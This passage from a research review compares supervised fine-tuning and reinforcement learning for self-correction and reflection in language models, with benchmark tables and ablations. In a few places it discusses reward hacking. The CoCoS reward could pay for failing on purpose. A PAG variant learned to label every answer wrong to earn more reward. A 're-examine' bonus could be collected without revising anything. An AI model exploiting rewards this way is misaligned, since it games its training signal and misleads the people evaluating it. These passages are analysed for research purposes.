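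Turn-SFT and Turn-RL both learn from stored first attempts, so comparing them comes closer to testing the effect of the training signal. Across three models and three benchmarks, revision gained more under Turn-RL than under Turn-SFT in six of the nine cases, less in two and the same in one. The gains under Turn-RL varied widely. On MBPP, revision gained 19.0 points for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and lost 0.2 for Llama-3.2-1B, while under Turn-SFT it gained between 0.2 and 1.0 points on all three models.

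CoCoS finished ahead of Turn-RL in eight of the nine cases, but not always because it revised better. With DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP, revision raised CoCoS from 48.2% to 60.4% and Turn-RL from 36.4% to 55.4%. Turn-RL fixed a larger share of its wrong first attempts (31% against 25%) but finished behind because its first attempts were worse. This model still learned to revise when RL used stored first attempts, although Kumar and colleagues had found that revision gains almost vanished without fresh ones.

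The CoCoS reward is odd in a way that matters for the question. With two attempts it is

$$R = (r_2 - r_1) + \gamma r_1, \qquad \gamma = 0.5,$$

and it applies to the tokens of both attempts. If each attempt simply passes or fails, then failing and recovering earns 1, while being right twice earns only 0.5. That looks like an invitation to fail on purpose. But a right first attempt earns $0.5 - b$ on average, where $b$ is the break rate, and a wrong one earns the fix rate $f$. Being right at first pays better as long as $f < 0.5 - b$, and at the rates in the table (20% against 46%) it does, comfortably. A model that became very good at repairs would lose that incentive.

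In the real experiments, $r$ is the share of unit tests that a program passes. When Cho and colleagues replaced this share with an all-or-nothing reward, the Qwen model's first attempts stayed at 45.0%, but the gain from revising fell from 9.2 points to 6.2. Partial credit therefore accounts for about a third of the gain, and none of the SFT methods gave partial credit.

The methods also sample very different numbers of responses. Turn-SFT chose its examples from ten candidate programs per problem, or 3,740 in total. CoCoS sampled about 190,000 responses over 1,500 steps with a batch size of 128. Nobody tested Turn-SFT with a comparable number of samples.

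### SFT first, then RL

Most later methods use SFT and then RL, which lets us see how much each stage adds. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained three models to alternate between solving a problem and verifying the solution. Its SFT stage used only 3,000 to 5,000 examples per model. Each example contained up to three wrong solutions, sampled from the model itself, and ended with a right one. GPT-4 wrote the verifications, which were introduced by the phrase "Wait, let me recheck my solution." The loss excluded the wrong solutions, so the model learned to write the checks and the final solution but not the mistakes.

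The RL stage used about 10,000 further problems. One version based the reward only on the last answer, while the other gave a separate reward for every solution and every verification. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems, followed by the average over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 / 36.6% | 51.2 / 35.3% | 51.0 / 35.6% |
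| SFT on corrections | 49.6 / 36.7% | 61.2 / 42.4% | 81.6 / 59.3% |
| SFT, then RL on the last answer | 55.0 / 40.3% | 64.8 / 44.1% | 84.4 / 62.4% |
| SFT, then RL on every step | 53.6 / 38.2% | 65.4 / 44.2% | 83.4 / 62.0% |
| SFT on another model's long traces | 51.4 / 39.5% | 60.4 / 42.0% | 80.2 / 58.4% |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT supplied 30.6 of the 33.4 points gained on MATH. Much of that gain probably came from ability the model already had, since it is a base model and the developer's instruction-tuned version scores 83.2%. On Llama, which was already instruction-tuned, SFT added almost nothing and RL added several points. Final accuracy doesn't show whether a model gives better first answers or corrects them better, but Ma and colleagues also measured how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Compared with SFT alone, both kinds of RL led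 the model to fix a larger share of its wrong answers and spoil a smaller share of its right ones.

RL also used 10,000 extra problems that no version of the SFT model trained on, so part of the difference could come from more data.

In the same study, Ma and colleagues also repeated the RL stage offline, with responses sampled in advance instead of during the updates. For Qwen2-7B, average accuracy was 44.1% or 44.3%, depending on the reward, the same as with online RL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was about one point lower than with online RL. Wrong responses still counted against the model in both cases. So most of the benefit remained without constant resampling, at least for final accuracy and after SFT on the model's own mistakes.

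Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, used a similar recipe, SPOC, on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They built the SFT examples entirely from the model's own text, without a stronger model. The model saw a correct solution beside the one it was checking and wrote a short verdict. The examples included both right answers to accept and wrong ones to replace. When the two kinds had roughly equal weight, the fine-tuned model judged solutions more accurately and the later RL was more stable. The mix of right and wrong answers also mattered in Kumar and colleagues' SFT experiments.

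SPOC's two stages together raised MATH accuracy by 8.8 points on the smaller model and 11.6 on the larger. The gains on the 2024 AIME were 3.3 and 6.7 points, or one and two problems out of 30. In the RL stage, Zhao, Xu and colleagues found that a variant of RLOO, which trains on all sampled responses and makes the worse ones less likely, did better than RAFT, which trains only on the best ones. RAFT is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so this looks like evidence for penalising bad responses, but the stronger RLOO version also had separate rewards for each solution and verdict.

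### Why RL often needs SFT before it

SFT prepares models for RL in several ways. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned on 144,000 coding examples to teach their models a readable format so that their programs would run, rather than to improve their skill. The resulting Qwen model solved only 9.0% of MBPP problems, compared with 43.8% for the original model with three worked examples in its prompt. In S²R and SPOC, SFT teaches the model to alternate between solutions and verdicts, since an ordinary model rarely does so and RL can't reward a pattern that never appears in the samples.

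Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) reached the same view in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, although their experiment otherwise favoured RL. RL could improve their model only after SFT had stabilised its output format. This applies to their model more than to models in general. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no SFT, and Jiang and colleagues started RL directly from instruction-tuned models, which can already hold a conversation.

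### Rewarding the verdict

In PAG, a method developed by Jiang and colleagues, the model writes a verdict on its first answer and revises only if the verdict is "wrong". RL rewards correct answers and correct verdicts separately. The training uses no correction examples, so any change in judgement comes from RL.

With PAG, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model recognised 76.4% of its wrong MATH answers as wrong, up from 14.3%, and accepted 94.2% of its right ones. SCoRe had barely changed the share of wrong answers it recognised. For this skill, rewarding the verdict matters far more than using multi-turn RL alone.

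However, judging its answers more accurately did not make the model much better at revising them. PAG's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.3% between attempts, the same 2.0-point gain as SCoRe on that model. The model correctly flagged a wrong first answer on around 15% of all problems but corrected few of them, which suggests that once a model can spot most of its errors, finding the right answer becomes the harder part. On Llama 3 8B, PAG gained 1.6 points from revising and SCoRe gained 3.2, although PAG finished higher because its first answers were better.

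Two ablations show that self-correction depends heavily on the details of the reward. When the model had to revise every answer regardless of its verdict, it soon stopped changing its answers, as it did under plain multi-turn RL. When rewards from the second attempt also counted towards the verdict before it, the model labelled every answer wrong, because that verdict always gave it another chance to earn reward.

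Self-rewarding correction, a related method by Xiong and colleagues, relies on extensive SFT followed by single-turn RL. Jiang and colleagues quote its scores on Llama 3 8B as 25.0% before correction and 29.4% after. It gained more from correction than PAG did but finished 7.3 points lower. The two groups trained their models separately, so the difference can't be attributed to SFT.

Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026), in *Think, Look, and Revise*, trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to check the output of tools such as an object detector. The tools supply new evidence, so this is not intrinsic self-correction, but the ablation is unusually clean because it adds a reward for self-correction to an otherwise fixed recipe. On BLINK-HARD, a test of visual perception, the model scored 54.7% after SFT. RL that rewarded only right answers and correct format raised the score to 56.8%, and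 adding the self-correction reward raised it to 61.2%.

The extra reward is +1 if the trace contains the word "re-examine" and the answer is right, −1 if it contains the word and the answer is wrong, and 0 if it doesn't contain the word. A model could get the bonus without changing any answers, by writing "re-examine" on problems it would have gotten right anyway. The higher accuracy suggests that it learned something more useful than that, but how often it writes the word is not evidence of reflection here.

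### Preferences between single steps

RL isn't the only way to push a model away from bad responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses stored pairs of responses and trains the model to favour the better one. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies it to single reasoning steps in two stages. The first stage pairs a right next step with a wrong one. The second starts from a history $h$ that already ends in a wrong step. The preferred continuation $c^+$ announces a mistake and gives the corrected step, while the rejected continuation $s^-$ carries on from the error. Training minimises

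$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^+ \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^- \mid h)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the correction becomes more likely relative to ignoring the error. The model does not sample anything during training.

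Both stages together raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K across seven models. The first stage alone, which contains no corrections, raised accuracy by 0.9 and 0.3 points, so most of the improvement on MATH came from better ordinary steps. On one Qwen2-7B model, training only on corrections slightly lowered MATH accuracy, from 53.9% to 53.1%, while using both stages raised it to 55.6%.

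The study includes no SFT model trained on the same pairs. Its closest comparison is LEMMA, which uses SFT on 88,900 examples of errors and corrections. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LEMMA scored 48.5% on MATH, compared with 51.0% for the preference method and 50.4% for the original model. LEMMA flagged 49.9% of wrong steps and the preference method 33.2%, so catching more errors did not produce more correct answers. The paper attributes this to the weaknesses of SFT, but it groups LEMMA with S²R, which includes an RL stage.

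### What supervised training can do

SFT looks weakest when its examples contain mistakes made by someone else or by an earlier version of the model. In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that weakness while keeping a supervised loss. Their method, RISE, lets the current model attempt a problem over several turns, finds better responses to follow its failed attempts, and fine-tunes the model on the result, giving more weight to responses with higher rewards. It then repeats the process with the new model. On mathematics problems, models trained this way improved over successive turns and solved more of the harder problems.

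Like RL, RISE trains on the model's own mistakes, uses a reward and gives the model several attempts. But it has no negative coefficient, so a poor response gets little weight, and training never directly lowers its probability. Its success suggests that self-correction over several turns doesn't require penalties, though it doesn't show whether they would help.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied pretraining. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic grade-school math problems whose solutions included wrong steps, each immediately followed by a retraction and the right step. Models trained on these solutions reasoned more accurately than models trained only on flawless ones, even when errors were frequent. The training loss was ordinary next-token prediction, the same as in SFT, so imitation can teach a model to recover from mistakes. But light fine-tuning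 on the same kind of data did not have this effect in models pretrained on flawless solutions. How much of the model changes, and when, may matter as much as the choice of loss. The problems are far more uniform than real mathematics, though, and the inserted errors are of a few known types.

Fine-tuning can work on more realistic problems if the dataset is large. *S³cMath* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) inserted wrong steps and their corrections into existing solutions and masked part of the loss. The models improved on GSM8K and MATH after SFT alone, but the dataset had about 927,000 examples, roughly 200 to 300 times as many as S²R used in its SFT stage.

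### Does SFT fail on new tasks?

Chu and colleagues compared RL and SFT on GeneralPoints, a card game in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, and V-IRL, a task of navigating city streets. They trained models under one set of rules, then tested them with changed rules, such as a different value for the face cards, and with changed visual conditions. RL improved performance under the changed conditions, while SFT tended to fit the training rules and did worse.

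Verification contributed to this result. During RL, the model received a checker's feedback on whether its attempt had succeeded, and it could then try again. Allowing more rounds of checking and retrying improved performance under the new rules. The experiment supports RL with repeated attempts, but it doesn't test intrinsic self-correction because the feedback came from outside the model.

SFT has a better record in the correction studies. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on mathematics, then tested it on four kinds of task outside mathematics.

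| | Logic (FOLIO) | Code (CRUXEval) | Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | Science (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.9% | 40.8% | 61.1% | 46.0% |
| After SFT | 58.1% | 48.0% | 88.7% | 49.8% |
| After SFT and RL | 61.6% | 50.9% | 90.8% | 50.0% |

SFT produced most of the improvement on all four. Some of that is probably better formatting from a base model, but a model that had only memorised its training examples would not improve like this. In the code experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Self-Corrector also gained 5.9 points from revision on ODEX, a benchmark it had not trained on. CoCoS gained the same amount, while Turn-SFT gained 0.2.

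*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, attributes the difference in generalization to data and proposes closing it by filtering the SFT examples. GRPO already filters in effect, since it learns nothing from problems that the model always or never solves. Ma and colleagues found that selection mattered within RL too. Their offline version scored 83.4% on MATH when trained on 1,805 problems that the model solved between 10% and 70% of the time, and 80.6% when trained on the full set. An SFT run on unfiltered data therefore differs from RL in its choice of problems as well as its loss.

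### Which ingredients remain confounded

The table lists the comparison that comes closest to isolating each ingredient, with the main thing that stands in the way.

| Ingredient | Closest comparison | What else differs or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts from the current model | Kumar and colleagues' ablation of SCoRe | One model, one benchmark; Turn-RL gained without them on one small model |
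| Sampling during training | Online against offline RL, by Ma and colleagues | Measures final accuracy, not fixes and breaks |
| Penalties for bad responses | RLOO against RAFT, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues | RLOO also had rewards for each step |
| Reward for right verdicts | PAG against SCoRe, by Jiang and colleagues | PAG also makes revision optional |
| Reward for correction | RL with and without the bonus, by Cheng and colleagues | Tools supply evidence; the bonus depends on a marker word |
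| SFT or RL on the same stored first attempts | Turn-SFT against Turn-RL, by Cho and colleagues | Partial credit, penalties and sampled revisions all change together |

Training can improve a model's solutions or only the choice between them. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) tests the choice alone by freezing the model that writes the steps and training a small gate to accept each step or reject it and sample again. Across three reasoning models, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.4 to 10.1 points over ordinary generation, while token use rose by 21% to 40%. Because the model writing the steps did not change, the gain came from choosing which steps to keep and from the extra samples that rejection allows.

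The evidence is strongest for rewarding verdicts and for including right answers that the model should keep, both of which are possible with or without RL. Penalties for wrong responses are the only listed ingredient that ordinary SFT can't copy, and their effect is also the least well isolated. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give SFT and RL the same problems, sampled responses and number of updates, and change only whether wrong responses count against the model.

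## Better first answers or better corrections inside a reasoning trace

Outside the two-attempt experiments, most current models recheck their work within a single reasoning trace, without being told to revise. Training could improve the first answer they reach or their ability to correct it afterwards. Kang and colleagues measured the two effects separately and found that both SFT and RL help mainly by improving the first answer. This is evidence against the view that RL, unlike SFT, teaches correction.

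### Splitting a trace at its answers

Kang and colleagues give the problem and the line-numbered trace to an extractor, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The extractor records every line that states a candidate answer or is only a trivial step away from one. If the problem asks for the last three digits of a number, a line that gives the number as 7000456 counts as the candidate answer 456. The extractor does not solve the problem or judge the answer. A rule-based program then marks each candidate as right (T) or wrong (F), and each pair of successive candidates falls into one of five types.

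| Transition | What happens to the answer | Kang and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|
| T→T | Stays right | Confirmatory |
| F→F (same) | Stays wrong and does not change | Confirmatory |
| F→T | Changes from wrong to right | Corrective |
| F→F (different) | Changes from one wrong answer to another | None |
| T→F | Changes from right to wrong | None |

The human readers who accepted 94% of the extractions saw only the candidates the extractor had found, so their check doesn't cover any it missed. Changing the extractor model or the wording of its prompt made little difference to where the first candidate appeared.

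### What reflection adds in finished models

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90% of reflections confirmed an earlier answer. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to its accuracy.

Four of the models were trained with RL, and the other four by distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's traces. Reflection added an average of 2.5 points for the RL models and 2.7 for the distilled ones, which shows no sign of an advantage for RL. The comparison is loose because the models differ in many other ways and the distilled ones learned from models that had been trained with RL.

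The 90% figure depends partly on how often a model repeats its answer. If a trace corrects its answer once and then confirms it five times, only one reflection in six is corrective, even though that correction determined the final answer. Mistral's Magistral Small gave an average of 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH500, the easiest of the benchmarks, and 3.9 on AIME 2024. Most of the models likewise did more rechecking on easy problems than on hard ones.

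The gain in points also depends on how many first answers were wrong. The table averages the published results over the eight models and also gives the gain as a share of wrong first answers, after subtracting the right answers that the models changed to wrong ones.

| Benchmark | First answer | Final answer | Gain in points | Gain as a share of wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.2% | 73.8% | 0.6 | 2% |
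| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 2.1 | 5% |
| AMC | 88.4% | 89.0% | 0.6 | 5% |
| OlympiadBench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 5.9 | 19% |
| MATH500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 3.8 | 42% |

On MATH500 reflection removed about two-fifths of the errors, which is hardly marginal. On the two AIME sets it removed almost none.

Some of the MATH500 gain may come from extractor errors. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, the trace will seem to start wrong and then correct itself. The human readers rejected about 6% of candidates, and only 9% of first answers on MATH500 were wrong, so even a few such errors would matter. They are probably less likely on AIME, where answers are always whole numbers.

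In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found even less correction in the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ (from Alibaba's Qwen team) made after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, but only by changing their formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the trace just after that answer and added instructions and examples for finding the cause of the error, considering alternatives and changing strategy. The models then reached the right answer in 43 cases, which suggests they could often have corrected themselves but didn't. But all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, so the test can't measure how often the added text would turn a right answer wrong. The models might also have got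 some of the 43 right on a second try without it.

### What SFT on reflective traces teaches

Models improve when they train on long traces full of confirmations, although confirmations rarely change an answer. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended with the right answer and had stated it more than six times. They cut each trace at its first candidate answer, at its second, and so on up to its sixth, then had the model that wrote the trace give a final answer from each cut.

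This produced six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Because longer traces use more tokens, the set cut at the sixth candidate covered only 3,405 problems, while the set cut at the first covered 6,754. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set.

With Qwen3-8B's traces, cutting at the sixth candidate instead of the first raised final accuracy by an average of 4.05 points, despite the smaller number of problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points and reflection for 0.3, even though the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, reflection accounted for a larger share of the gain, 1.15 of 3.8 points, and better first answers accounted for the other 2.65.

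Kang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that repeated checks help the model solve new problems by showing it several ways to solve the same one. The design also limits what the experiment can show about correction, because every training trace gives the right answer wherever it is cut. The added reflections must therefore almost all confirm right answers, which gives a model little chance to learn how to fix a wrong answer.

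The next experiment did include corrections. For each of about 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues had two Qwen3-8B traces, one that corrected a wrong answer at least once and one that only confirmed a right answer (T→T). They mixed the two kinds of trace in five proportions and fine-tuned the same two models on the mixes.

| Problems with a corrective trace | Llama fix rate | Llama accuracy | Qwen fix rate | Qwen accuracy |
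|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

The fix rate here is measured for each pair of successive candidate answers, so a long trace can offer several chances to correct an error. Neither the fix rate nor accuracy shows a trend for either model. Examples of successful correction taught correction no better than examples without any.

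This is good evidence against one way of using SFT, but it doesn't rule out others. The training traces contained Qwen3-8B's mistakes rather than those of the models being trained, and Kumar and colleagues blamed the same mismatch for the weakness of Pair-SFT. A trace also counted as corrective if it contained a single correction among many confirmations, so even the 100% set may have had few corrections to learn from. In Cho and colleagues' code experiments, every SFT example was a correction, and the model learned to repair a fifth of its wrong programs.

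### Before and after RL

Kang and colleagues also compared two open models before and after RL. MiroMind-M1-RL-7B started from a model that had been through SFT on long traces, and MiroMind-M1-RL-32B started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| | Change in first-answer accuracy | Change in what reflection adds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model | +7.7 points | +0.1 points |
| 32B model | +4.6 points | +0.3 points |

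Nearly all of the improvement had therefore happened by the time the models gave their first answer. This fits Kumar and colleagues' result for single-turn RL, which improved first attempts but did not make revisions useful. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because SCoRe's gains came from rewarding two attempts, while Kang and colleagues tested RL on single traces.

Reflection can correct a slightly larger share of errors after RL even if the number of points it adds to accuracy stays about the same. For example, if first-answer accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.7% and reflection's contribution went from 3.0 to 3.1 points, reflection would remove 9.6% of the remaining errors, up from 7.5%. Kang and colleagues don't give fix and break rates before and after RL, so readers can't check whether something like this happened.

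Both starting models had already learned from long traces to recheck their work, so if RL mainly brings out reflection in models that rarely reflect, this comparison would not show it.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, instead applied zero-RL to a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the average number of times it wrote "Wait" rose from 0.3 to 5.7 per response.

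To locate the source of the gain, Zhang and colleagues generated responses with the base model but substituted the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL model did, recovered 35%. Inserting reflective words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later replacements. RL made this model write far more reflection markers, but its accuracy depended on more than their presence. The study measures final answers, so it leaves open whether zero-RL improves correction or first answers.

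The reward may be another reason why RL did so little for correction. Kang and colleagues don't describe the reward in the MiroMind runs. If it scored only the final answer, as RL for mathematics commonly does, correcting a mistake earned no more than avoiding it, which is the same weakness that plain multi-turn RL has.

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, tried a finer reward called DASH, which splits each trace at its candidate answers and gives each segment its own advantage, positive if the segment ends on a right answer and negative if on a wrong one. Repeated confirmations earn less and less. In a trace that goes from 398 to the correct answer, 408, and back, DASH reinforces the segment that found 408 and penalises the one that abandoned it, while GRPO usually penalises every token.

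GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO improved the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model but left it poor at recovering from wrong intermediate answers. Adding DASH often raised its recovery rate on AIME problems. It also raised average accuracy over four benchmarks, from 56.95% to 57.48% with GRPO and from 58.13% to 59.45% with Dr. GRPO.

These gains are small, and they don't come from dividing up the credit alone. DASH also gives partial credit to traces that reached the right answer but didn't end with it. Without that partial credit, the GRPO version averaged 54.6%, which is worse than plain GRPO. Lee and colleagues' results therefore offer some support for blaming the final-answer reward, but they don't isolate its effect.

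### Are later solutions useless or harmful?

After finding one solution, a model often works through the problem again. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors") that these later solutions do more harm than good. They compared first and later solutions by five models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues left out cases where both solutions were right. Of the rest, 75% to 83% were wrong both times, 13% to 21% went from right to wrong, and 1% to 7% went from wrong to right. The fix rate is therefore between 1% and 8%, in the same low range as the rates in Kang and colleagues' corrective-data experiment. The 21% isn't a break rate, because the denominator omits right answers that stayed right, although Jiang, Dong and colleagues treat it as the chance that a later solution misleads the model.

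Later solutions may not do much net harm. Qwen3-8B had nearly three times as many right-to-wrong cases as wrong-to-right ones on AIME 2025, yet Kang and colleagues found that its accuracy there rose from 67.9% at the first answer to 70.8% at the end. The difference may arise because a model can write a wrong later solution and still finish on its earlier answer.

An ablation in *FoE* also weakens the claim. Jiang, Dong and colleagues interrupted the model at intervals, asked for its current answer in four different ways, and ended the trace once the answers agreed. This alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points for each of seven models on five benchmarks. If later solutions seriously reduced accuracy, removing them should have helped more. Stopping early did shorten the traces considerably, by about 45% of tokens for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025.

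Always stopping at the first candidate answer is less safe. When Kang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, the model used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Allowing up to three candidates on problems that seemed likely to need correction reduced the loss to 2.9 points.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues propose that later solutions fail because errors cause further errors. They used a language model to link each error in a trace to the earlier error that caused it, forming trees. When they corrected an error but left its cause in place, the same cause produced a new error within 15 steps in 84% of cases. When they corrected the error at the root of a tree, the tree had 58% fewer errors. By this account, rechecking helps little if it fixes only the most recent error.

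### Reflections that only affirm

In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied self-affirming reflections, which are steps that re-examine earlier work only to approve it. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to find such steps in 500 solutions by a small distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The labels were 80.6% accurate against manual labels on 20 problems.

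The distilled model gave lower probabilities to the opening words of self-affirming reflections than to those of other reflections. When Liu and colleagues had it continue several times from the same point, it sometimes rechecked and sometimes carried on. They used the difference in probability to remove some of the affirmations without retraining, by blocking "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold.

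| Model | Threshold | Change in length | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.9 | −18.7% | 64.9 → 64.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.7 | −14.3% | 81.3 → 82.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.7 | −11.1% | 88.2 → 88.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.7 | −9.1% | 92.2 → 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | −8.4% | 92.5 → 91.9% |

These models could skip some of their rechecks with almost no loss of accuracy. The table uses the threshold that Liu and colleagues highlighted for each model after trying five, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. For the 7-billion-parameter model, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 turned a gain of 0.7 points into a loss of 1.1. The method also blocks some useful reflections, because it relies on the probability of one word rather than on whether the earlier step was right.

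RL can also reduce reflection if the reward favours brevity. Liu and colleagues tested an existing version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained with RL to prefer shorter correct answers. Its responses were 40.5% shorter than the original model's, and its average accuracy on three benchmarks was 66.6%, up from 63.2%. It still wrote self-affirming reflections, and its responses were longer than the original's on about 6% of MATH500 questions.

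### Checks before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' definition of reflection leaves out corrections made before the first candidate answer, so those corrections count towards first-answer accuracy. Their comparison therefore can't show whether a model makes fewer mistakes after RL or catches more of them before it first answers.

Models do make corrections of this kind. In one trace from Chen and colleagues' collection, DeepSeek-R1 used the coordinates in a diagram to calculate a triangle's area as 81, although the problem gave the area of one part of the triangle as 288. The model worked out that the diagram was not to scale and started again. Zhang and colleagues give an AIME problem on which the base model counted two families of solutions without noticing that they overlapped. The RL model checked for the overlap and got the right answer.

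*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tests error-finding, a skill needed for such corrections. The experimenters planted one error in each worked solution to arithmetic and equation-solving problems and asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to find the earliest wrong step. The model sometimes picked the right step and sometimes a later one. Because the experimenters asked it to find an error, the test doesn't show how often a model would look for one unprompted.

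Jiang, Dong and colleagues found that reflection was best early in a trace. From Qwen3-8B's first solution to its last, the number of reflections fell by 62.5%, their completeness score by 68.2% and their depth score by 82.1%. First solutions are often longer, which may explain part of the drop in number but not the lower scores.

They also inserted prompts that told the model it had made an error near the start of the trace. If the model was still working on its first solution, it made a real correction 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, it usually reworded the text and kept the faulty reasoning (64.2%) or left the error alone (31.1%). This task is easier than intrinsic self-correction because the model is told about the error, but the difference between first and later solutions suggests that models correct themselves better before they settle on an answer.

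## Whether reflection exists before fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

A model may learn to reflect during pretraining, from ordinary text or from reasoning traces in the data. On this view, SFT and RL then bring the habit out, reshape it or suppress it, and DeepSeek's "aha moment" was the growth of something its base model could already do. Comparisons of SFT with RL tend to assume instead that one of the two has to teach a model to reflect.

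Whether researchers find reflection in a base model depends on what they look for. Many base models can recover from a mistake when prompted to reconsider, but they seldom recheck their work unprompted, and many hardly ever write "wait".

### Recovering from planted errors

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model family whose developers also publish versions saved partway through pretraining. The checkpoints had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters and had not been trained with SFT or RL.

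The company's researchers built six datasets from mathematics, code, logic and trivia benchmarks. For most of them, a stronger model added small errors to correct solutions so that they led to wrong answers. The researchers gave the checkpoint the question, the faulty solution and the word "Wait," and had it continue. In a harder version, the checkpoint had written the faulty solution itself.

Across the 240 combinations of 40 checkpoints and six datasets, the checkpoint recovered from at least one planted error in 231 and from at least one of its own errors in 154. A single success is a weak test, because the planted-error set for GSM8K contained 9,070 faulty solutions, and some of the logic questions are multiple choice, so a model that changes its answer will sometimes be right by luck. The sets of the models' own errors were much smaller, with 68 to 140 questions for GSM8K, and harder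 by design, because they kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly.

The trends over pretraining are more informative. Across the six datasets, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pretraining compute ranged from 0.70 to 0.84 on planted errors, but from 0.09 to 0.69 on the models' own errors. The rate at which checkpoints explicitly acknowledged their own errors rose more steadily than their accuracy on those errors, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.88. More pretraining seems to have improved the models' ability to acknowledge their mistakes more than their ability to fix them. Jiang and colleagues also found this gap when they trained a model to judge its answers.

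However, every solution in these tests was wrong, so a checkpoint that always wrote "I made a mistake" would have a perfect acknowledgement rate. The experiment measures something like a fix rate but can't measure the break rate, because there were no right answers for the model to change to wrong ones.

Essential AI also varied the prompt on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. With no added word, later checkpoints still solved more of the problems, usually without mentioning the error. Adding "Wait, I made a mistake" helped most, and "Wait," alone fell in between. Accuracy after "Wait," closely followed a weighted average,

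$$\text{acc}_{\text{wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1 - e)\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{none}},$$

where $e$ is the share of responses that acknowledged an error after "Wait,", $\text{acc}_{\text{mistake}}$ is the accuracy after the full admission, and $\text{acc}_{\text{none}}$ is the accuracy from responses that had no added word and didn't mention an error. A checkpoint that noticed the error therefore did about as well as one that read an explicit admission of it.

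The ability appears very early in pretraining. After 38 billion tokens, about 1% of its eventual pretraining, one 7-billion-parameter checkpoint continued from the word "Wait," by writing that 42.6 is not a whole number. But the experimenters had supplied that word, so these results show that a base model can reconsider when prompted, not that it does so unprompted.

### How often base models reflect unprompted

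Without such a prompt, reflection can be rare. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found it in about 0.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses to MATH500. A distilled model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reflected in almost every response.

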